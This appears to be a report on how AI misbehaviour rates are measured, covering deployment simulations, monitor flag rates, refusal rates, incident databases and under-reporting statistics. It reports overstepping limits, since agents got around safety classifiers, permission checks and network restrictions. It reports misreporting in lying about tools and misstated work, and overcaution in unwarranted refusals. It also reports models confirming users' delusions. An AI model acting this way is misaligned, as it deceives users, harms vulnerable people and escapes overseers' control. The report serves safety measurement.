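Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation correctly predicted which behaviours would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which cover nine kinds of disallowed content and reuse production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the tests in seven (54%).

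Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The others come from earlier releases, for which the researchers made their predictions in hindsight. Three of the tests' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the tests could not predict any change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases and the tests in seven. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the tests in nine.

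The forecast rates were usually close to the true ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so one bad forecast had a large effect. The simulation predicted that the rate of invented facts would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

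The simulation beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Its best result was for lying about tools, where it forecast 198.2 cases per 100,000 and the real rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8. Developers can't use this pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, however, because they don't know before the release which rates will change.

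The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which ChatGPT uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own production conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation's software and tools. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how they ran the model, which they have since fixed.

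The audit for new misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in hindsight that the audit would have caught it before that release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch a rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

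The real rates also varied from week to week. In the median category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts (the standing instructions the model receives) during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Someone comparing one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

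Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests to other systems. An unreleased model with live tools could cause the harm the researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

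They tested this on about 120,000 agent runs by OpenAI employees. Another model, used to distinguish real runs from simulated ones, mistook simulated runs for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%. According to OpenAI, the rates in simulated GPT-5.4 runs were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

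### Can outsiders do the same with public chats?

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's production traffic, so OpenAI tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in production.

The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. This accuracy is enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but often not enough to rank two similar models on a particular behaviour.

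Sheahan and Carroll ran the test on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be 1 or 100. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat conversations and in production, even though the models in the original chats didn't have this fault.

WildChat was much worse for the six categories of agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since they also report an average error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six.

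The weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, not from OpenAI's coding agent, so nobody has yet shown how well WildChat predicts the behaviour of agents on long tasks.

An outside group can now forecast a new model's rates from WildChat, but it can't check the forecasts without production data. OpenAI's results suggest how large the errors might be for its own chat models. Other developers would have to run the same comparison on their own traffic before anyone could assume that their errors are similar.

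### Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs

Anthropic's largest published measurement, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for what it calls disempowerment, in which an AI leads people to believe false things, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential for disempowerment.

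The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. Some users described ordinary events as proof that people were stalking them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED". At 100 million conversations a day, there would be 76,000 such cases.

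The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

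The intervals are narrow because the sample is large, and they don't account for errors by the grader, Claude Opus 4.5. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. But a conversation that the human rated "moderate" and the grader rated "severe" would count as agreement, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the severe rates are. The study also excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intent.

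Rates differed by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of traffic, so if programmers moved to a separate product, the rate across the remaining conversations would rise even if Claude's behavior didn't change.

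The study also found a rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed over that time. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than average.

Whether Anthropic's rate is higher or lower than OpenAI's depends on which categories are compared. Anthropic's 0.076% covers fabricated information as well as delusions, while OpenAI counts the two separately. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions or mania in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies (0.005%), about a fifteenth of Anthropic's rate, but OpenAI's rate for invented facts is 0.32% of replies, more than four times Anthropic's. The units also differ, because Anthropic counted conversations, which can contain dozens of replies.

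### Rule-breaking by agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use Claude, mostly for coding and research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model).

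Anthropic gives the same upper limit for Claude Opus 5, whose violations included attempts to get around network restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists limits of 0.01% for circumventing restrictions and 0.0002% each for clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers.

These limits can't show whether one model is safer than another. True rates of 0.009% and 0.0001% would both appear as "fewer than 0.01%", although one is 90 times the other.

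A rate per completion can also make violations by agents look rarer than they are per task. Suppose an agent produces 200 completions in a typical run and breaks a rule in 0.005% of them. If each violation happens in a different run, 1% of runs contain one.

Monitor flags are far more common than these violations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a monitor that read only the model's output flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered. Another monitor, which also read the prompt, flagged 0.3% in an early version and 1% after Anthropic let it reason before answering. The traffic had also changed, so the new version may not explain the whole increase. The flags are unconfirmed, and treating the 1% as a violation rate would overestimate the true rate at least a hundredfold if the limit of 0.01% is right.

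### How often do deployed systems refuse?

Anthropic's clearest recent figure is for fallbacks, in which a safety filter passes a request from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, which means that fewer than 5% had at least one.

This figure includes both warranted and unwarranted fallbacks but excludes requests that Claude itself declined. To estimate the unwarranted share, Anthropic would have to grade a random sample of the fallbacks against its written rules. If 4% of sessions had a fallback and reviewers found that 70% of those sessions had an unwarranted one, the rate of unwarranted fallbacks would be 2.8% of all sessions.

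Anthropic has since loosened the filters, but the new overall rate is unclear. The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The filters still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If half of all affected sessions had involved only biology, an 85% cut in those sessions would reduce an overall rate of 5% to about 2.9%. If a tenth had, the rate would fall only to about 4.6%.

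Anthropic says the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 also produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those on Opus 5. The company says it is deliberately blocking some harmless requests while it improves the filters, but it does not give a false-alarm rate.

A third set of safeguards limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models. In a system card passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This was a forecast of how often the safeguards would act, so it also doesn't show how many of the affected requests would be harmless.

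Two older figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that the company trained to block help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the first version increased refusals in production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and in 2026 that the successor had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Most of these refusals were probably unwarranted, because requests for help with such weapons are rare in ordinary traffic, but neither figure separates warranted refusals from unwarranted ones. Both figures also exclude refusals by Claude itself and by filters for other subjects.

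Refusal rates on tests can be far higher. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. In one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, produced 95% of the answers to requests sent to Fable 5.1. These results matter to biologists and security engineers, whose work resembles the tests, but they don't estimate how often a typical user encounters a refusal.

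OpenAI's 20 categories don't include unwarranted refusals. The closest category is asking for needless confirmation instead of completing a task, which GPT-5.4 did at a rate of 17.6 per 100,000 replies. A model that became more cautious could therefore improve in most of the disallowed-content categories while refusing more harmless requests, and the published rates wouldn't show the increase in refusals.

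### Bans, police referrals and revenue

Developers also publish figures on how they enforce their rules against users. These figures describe the developer's actions and can rise or fall without any change in how often the AI system breaks its own rules.

The number of banned accounts depends on how hard a developer looks for misuse and what it bans people for. If a developer installs a better detector and its bans rise from 10,000 accounts in one quarter to 30,000 in the next, misuse may have stayed the same. One person may also have opened hundreds of the accounts, and some of the users may have broken the rules months earlier. The AI system may have refused all of their requests, in which case the bans would reflect attempted misuse and no violations by the system.

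A count of police referrals, such as OpenAI's for the third quarter of 2026, also depends on which threats the company considers serious enough to report. If a company lowers that threshold after a violent crime, referrals will rise even if users make no more threats than before. Dividing the count by the number of users would give a rate of referrals, which doesn't measure how common dangerous conversations are.

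Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. This figure can't be converted into a share of conversations, because one large company can spend as much as thousands of ordinary subscribers. If that company broke a rule about who may use the service, for example, all of its spending could count even if every answer it received was harmless. The estimate does indicate how much income Anthropic might lose by removing such customers.

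### Which figures can readers compare?

Two rates are comparable if they use the same unit, definition and grader on similar traffic. Very few published figures meet this standard across companies, so most useful comparisons are between models from the same developer.

| Figure | Unit | Denominator | Grader | Main exclusions | Reasonable comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's distress estimates | User or message showing signs | Weekly users or all messages | OpenAI's detection system | None stated | Later OpenAI estimates with the same definitions |
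| Williams and colleagues' observed rates | Reply | Replies from GPT-5-series Thinking models in ChatGPT | GPT-5 Thinking | Business, API and coding-agent traffic; file attachments; users who opted out | Other models in the same study |
| OpenAI's WildChat rates | Newly written reply | About 100,000 public chats | GPT-5 Thinking | Private chats and anything after May 2024 | Other models on the same chats |
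| *Who's in Charge?* | Conversation | Consumer Claude conversations in one week | Claude Opus 4.5, after a screen by Haiku 4.5 | Business traffic and malicious users | Other chats graded with the study's published prompts |
| Anthropic's monitoring limits | Completion | Monitored internal completions | Claude monitors, with some human review | Unmonitored traffic and all customers | None, unless Anthropic publishes exact rates |
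| Fable 5 fallbacks | Session with at least one fallback | Fable 5 sessions around launch | The safety filters | Refusals by Claude itself | Later Fable sessions, if users' requests are similar |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Refusal caused by the filters | Production traffic | The filters | Refusals by Claude itself and by other filters | The first version and its successor, roughly |

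## What do public incident reports show, and what do they leave out?

Public incident reports show that a kind of failure has happened, and often how it happened. They can't show how frequently it happens, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported and outsiders don't know how much most systems are used. Outsiders still rely on these reports because developers hold the logs needed to calculate a rate.

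### How four collections find their cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions through a public web form, and its editors review them. Most of the evidence comes from news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, each with between one and 58 reports.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm also counts, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count, because its safeguard worked, and neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on. The database therefore excludes most violations by design. Atherton and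 McGregor add that it probably over-represents wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news, and they warn researchers not to treat its counts as safety rates without a sound denominator.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find cases. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 events a day concern AI, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The methodology page gives the average number of incidents and hazards per day as 10 in one place and 30 in another. The monitor may also count an event twice, because it is likely to treat an article that appears more than four days later as a new event. The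 OECD says its cases are probably only a subset of those worldwide, and it doesn't verify the news stories.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR took 24 from public documents and 18 from its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may reflect how much each company publishes, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave more. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, then chose the 18 cases because they were interesting. It says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

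For *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidate records and merged the duplicates, which left 487. Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases are missing, but Kumar and colleagues say the duplicates in their sources can't support such an estimate.

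Of the registry's records, 184 (38%) involved real harm. This percentage depends heavily on what people choose to publish. Among attacks seen in use and failures without an attacker, 179 of 202 records involved real harm, compared with only five of 285 among vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers published twice as many such findings and the same share involved real harm, the overall percentage would fall to about 24%, even if no agent had become safer.

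A single prolific source can also change the result. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but leaving out one security research website raised this to 31%. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say their counts don't estimate incidence, prevalence or the risk from a particular vendor.

### Why a count can rise

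TIME reporter Booth (2026) writes that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. But the database's own analysis attributes its low intake in 2022 to limited data collection, so the growth is measured from an artificially low base.

The three influences on a count of reports that Abraham and colleagues identify multiply together:

$$R = \lambda \times E \times \rho$$

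$R$ is the number of reports, $\lambda$ is the number of harmful events per use, $E$ is the number of uses, and $\rho$ is the share of harmful events that someone reports. The next table shows how reports about an invented coding agent could double while the agent becomes safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 25 million | +150% |
| Harmful events per million runs | 40 | 16 | −60% |
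| Harmful events | 400 | 400 | None |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% | +100% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | +100% |
| Reports per million runs | 2.0 | 1.6 | −20% |

Knowing the number of runs isn't enough, because the share of incidents that get reported can also change. If an agent's true incident rate fell by 60% while the share reported doubled from 5% to 10%, reports per million runs would fall by only 20%, from 2 to 1.6. If the share had tripled to 15%, reports would have risen to 2.4 per million runs, and the agent would have appeared to get worse.

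Drug regulators have the same difficulty. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, US reports of serious side effects rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Increased prescribing therefore explains only part of the rise, and the figures don't show how much of the rest came from more harm and how much from more reporting. In Ghana, annual reports rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Better reporting probably explains much of that increase, since medicines are unlikely to have become almost ten times as dangerous in six years.

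For most uses of AI, even $E$ is unknown. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nearly every large US company uses software to track job applicants, but nobody counts the hiring decisions that AI influences. In hospitals, the denominator could be the number of AI outputs, of clinicians' decisions in response to those outputs, or of patient visits during which an AI system is running.

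Researchers sometimes use a substitute for the amount of AI use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that programmers had given eight open-source tools on GitHub, counting older stars for less. Stars measure interest in the tools, not how many fakes people make with them, and one enthusiast could make thousands. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the share could fall just because journalists are writing more about AI companies' profits.

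### Do news reports track self-driving collisions?

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a count based on news reports can be checked against official records. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

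They first measured the correlation between the two series:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two counts in month $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The correlation is close to 1 if months with unusually many collisions also have unusually many database incidents, and close to 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The measured correlation was 0.123, and its square is 0.015, so a straight-line prediction from the database would account for only 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions. Slow reporting didn't explain the weak correlation. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months, the correlation peaked at 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

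They also used a set of rules to assign each month to one of their six phases, separately for each series. The two phases matched in 13 of 85 months, or 15.3%, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} \approx 0.062$$

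The phases could not match in 46 of the months. The database had no incidents in those months, so the rules assigned them to "no evidenced occurrence", but California recorded at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched only a third of the time.

The comparison shows that a count based on news stories can fail to track accidents even for a technology that journalists follow closely. But the database also included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the researchers excluded only in a later part of the study. The two sources might have agreed better if they had covered more similar events. News coverage of chatbot violations is unlikely to be more complete, though, because most violations leave no physical damage or police report.

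Abraham and colleagues think experts can learn more from the same database by reading the reports. They read them and picked out three events: the first incident involving Waymo's cars in California in 2016, the first involving its competitor Cruise in 2022, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise withdrew. The 2022 and 2023 events roughly coincided with important changes in the collision record.

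This is weaker evidence than a test with independent experts, because the researchers had already analysed the collision record. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in risk come mainly from changes in mileage. Their reading could therefore show when companies put more cars on the road, but not whether each car became safer.

### What drug safety shows about missing reports

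Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to drug regulators, but they usually don't. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. It compared the number of side effects that researchers in each study found by searching intensively with the number that reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

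The estimated total varies widely across that range. If 82% of cases go unreported, the true number is about 5.6 times the reported number. At 94% it is about 17 times, and at 98% it is 50 times.

Serious side effects often go unreported too. In studies of general practice, Hazell and Shakir found median under-reporting of 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious side effects was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. Staff at one Australian centre, by contrast, had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. To estimate the true number of cases, an analyst would multiply the reports by 25 in the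 Canadian study and by 1.4 at the Australian centre, so a multiplier from one setting can be badly wrong in another.

Even trained staff who see a side effect may not report it. In a survey of health professionals in Pakistan, 65.5% had seen a drug reaction, and only 57.4% of those had reported one to their hospital (Shamim, Sharib and colleagues, 2016, *Adverse drug reactions (ADRS) reporting*). *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

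Under-reporting isn't inevitable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator. At least ten smaller reporting systems supplement the main one, and aviation employees can report through several voluntary programmes. A bird strike is also easier to recognise than a subtle lie from a chatbot.

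AI companies have a reason to keep fewer records. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company that documents harm from its AI creates evidence for people who might sue it. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws without calling them incidents.

### From a violation to a published report

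Epidemiologists picture under-reporting as a surveillance pyramid. All cases form the base, and each higher layer contains only those that passed another step, such as seeing a doctor or getting a test. The multiplier method works down from the top by dividing the reported number by the share that passed each step:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{R}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k}$$

The estimate of 39 *Salmonella* illnesses for each confirmed case comes from this kind of reasoning. In the following invented example, a coding agent deletes files that its users told it to keep.

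| Step | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes protected files | | 20,000 |
| The user notices | 40% | 8,000 |
| The user complains in public | 10% | 800 |
| A journalist or researcher writes about it | 2% | 16 |
| Editors add it to a database | 50% | 8 |

An analyst sees only the eight published cases. Multiplying the four shares gives 0.0004, or one published case for every 2,500 deletions, so the estimated total is 8 × 2,500 = 20,000 deletions.

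The analyst won't know the shares exactly, and the errors compound. If all four true shares were half their assumed values, the total would be 320,000, and if all four were double, it would be 1,250.

Independent errors partly cancel, because one share may be too high while another is too low. If the range for each share is a 95% interval and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of $2^{\sqrt{4}} = 4$, so the range is 5,000 to 80,000. The number of published cases also varies by chance. With only eight published cases, this variation adds about as much uncertainty as a fifth unknown share and widens the range to about 4,200 to 94,000.

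Each share must also be measured only among the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose a survey finds that 3% of all users would complain in public about an AI error. People who have just lost their files are probably angrier, and in this example 10% of them complain. An analyst who used the 3% figure would estimate about 67,000 deletions instead of 20,000. Published cases are also likely to be unusually serious, so the analyst can't assume that the unpublished deletions did as much damage.

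Comparing active and passive surveillance directly avoids having to estimate each step. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared side effects found in an active study with those in spontaneous reports, both per 10,000 daily doses. A developer could do the same with logs and complaints. If a random sample of agent runs contains 20 wrongful deletions per 100,000 runs and users complain about one per 100,000, the multiplier for estimating deletions from complaints is 20.

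The developer doesn't need this multiplier for the runs it sampled, because it already has their rate. It could use the multiplier for a customer who keeps no logs, but only if that customer's users are about as likely to notice and complain as the users in the sampled runs. It would also have to measure the multiplier again after changing the complaint form or attracting a different kind of user.

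### What must companies report by law?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No general duty to publish reports |
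| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
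| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |

A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The draft gives companies two days to report a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious outcomes, according to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs.

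The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the serious incident reports.

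SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

All of these laws set the threshold far above an ordinary violation. The most common violation that OpenAI's graders found in GPT-5.4 was presenting invented facts as true, but an invented date in a homework answer doesn't injure anyone. If an invented drug dose did injure someone, the developer probably couldn't tell from its logs.

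In California, deception by an AI system can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured. But the model must have deceived its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Few if any of the cases on METR's list would clearly qualify. METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the cases, but no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

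Other countries have chosen different thresholds. Wei and Heim describe a Chinese regulation from 2023 that requires providers of generative AI to report any "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The regulation covers far more outputs, but it uses the state's definition of forbidden content instead of the developer's rules.

Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't necessarily produce a good count. Wei and Heim warn that companies may report less if they expect whoever receives the reports to fine them, and that few reporting systems manage to both help an industry learn and punish those responsible. McGregor says governments don't yet have the infrastructure to collect, analyse and share AI incident data at scale.

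An unwarranted refusal doesn't by itself trigger any of the duties in the table. If a chatbot refuses to explain a drug interaction to a nurse, the nurse looks it up elsewhere and no reportable event occurs. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably leave the case out too, since they exclude ordinary friction. The EU duty could apply in an extreme case, such as when a high-risk medical system wrongly denies someone urgent care, but only because of the harm that followed. A developer could therefore reduce its reportable incidents by making its system refuse more often, and the additional unwarranted refusals wouldn't appear in official reports or public databases.

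## Can overlapping lists reveal how many cases were missed?

Two incomplete lists can show roughly how many cases both missed, but only if they miss cases for unrelated reasons. Zoologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They net and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If the share is small, the pond must hold many fish. Epidemiologists use lists of patients instead of catches. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) successfully used the method to count actions missing from AI agents' logs. The method is unlikely to work on today's public incident databases because they draw on much the same news.

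### From two lists to an estimate

Suppose list A contains 60 violations and list B contains 40, and 12 of them appear on both.

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not on list A | 28 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |

The lists contain only 88 distinct cases. But list A includes 12 of the 40 cases on list B, or 30%. If list B's cases are typical, list A includes about 30% of all cases, so there are 60/0.3 = 200. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the overlap, this is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

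$$\frac{m}{n_B} = \frac{n_A}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{N} = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Both lists therefore missed about 112 cases.

The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is infinite if the lists share nothing. The statistician Douglas Chapman published a version in 1951 that reduces this bias:

$$\hat{N}_C = \frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{61 \times 41}{13} - 1 \approx 191$$

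*Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two reporting systems for that disease, gives a formula for the 95% interval. Here the interval runs from about 118 to 265. If the lists had shared only three cases, Chapman's estimate would be 624, with an interval from 121 to 1,127. *Estimating the Undetected Burden of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Hospitalizations in Adults* also found wide intervals in Tennessee in seasons when few patients appeared in both surveillance systems.

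*Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* points out that a series of case counts contains no information about the share missed unless someone can recognise the same individual twice. If a developer publishes only that it received 60 user complaints and 40 classifier flags, outsiders can't tell how many cases appear on both lists, so they can't use the overlap to estimate how many were missed.

### How the estimate goes wrong

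The method rests on five assumptions. The next table breaks one at a time, using lists of 60 and 40 cases throughout.

| Assumption | What happens instead | True number | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed population | List A covers January–June and list B April–September | 300 | 400 |
| Correct matching | The analyst fails to recognise 4 of the 12 shared cases | 200 | 300 |
| Independent lists | List B copies from list A, and the overlap rises to 24 | 200 | 100 |
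| Equal chances within a list | Serious cases are more likely to reach both lists, and the overlap rises to 16 | 200 | 150 |
| No false cases | 20 of the 60 cases on list A are not violations | 133 | 200 |

A closed population means that both lists draw on the same set of cases. In the first row, 100 cases occur every three months, but the lists can share only those from April to June. This assumption can fail for AI logs if one grader reads conversations from before an update and another reads conversations from after it. Articles about an incident can appear months or years later, so an analyst comparing news databases should select cases by the date of the incident.

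Matching is easy when both lists carry a conversation ID, but much harder for news stories. Paeth and colleagues describe reports of self-driving crashes that have no technical details to tell them apart, and some database entries cover a whole group of harms. Missed matches make the estimate too high, as *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* acknowledges about its own cautious matching rules. In *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, a study in Sierra Leone, names had several spellings and ages were uncertain. The researchers added an analysis that allowed for missed matches, but they had to choose the rate of missed matches arbitrarily.

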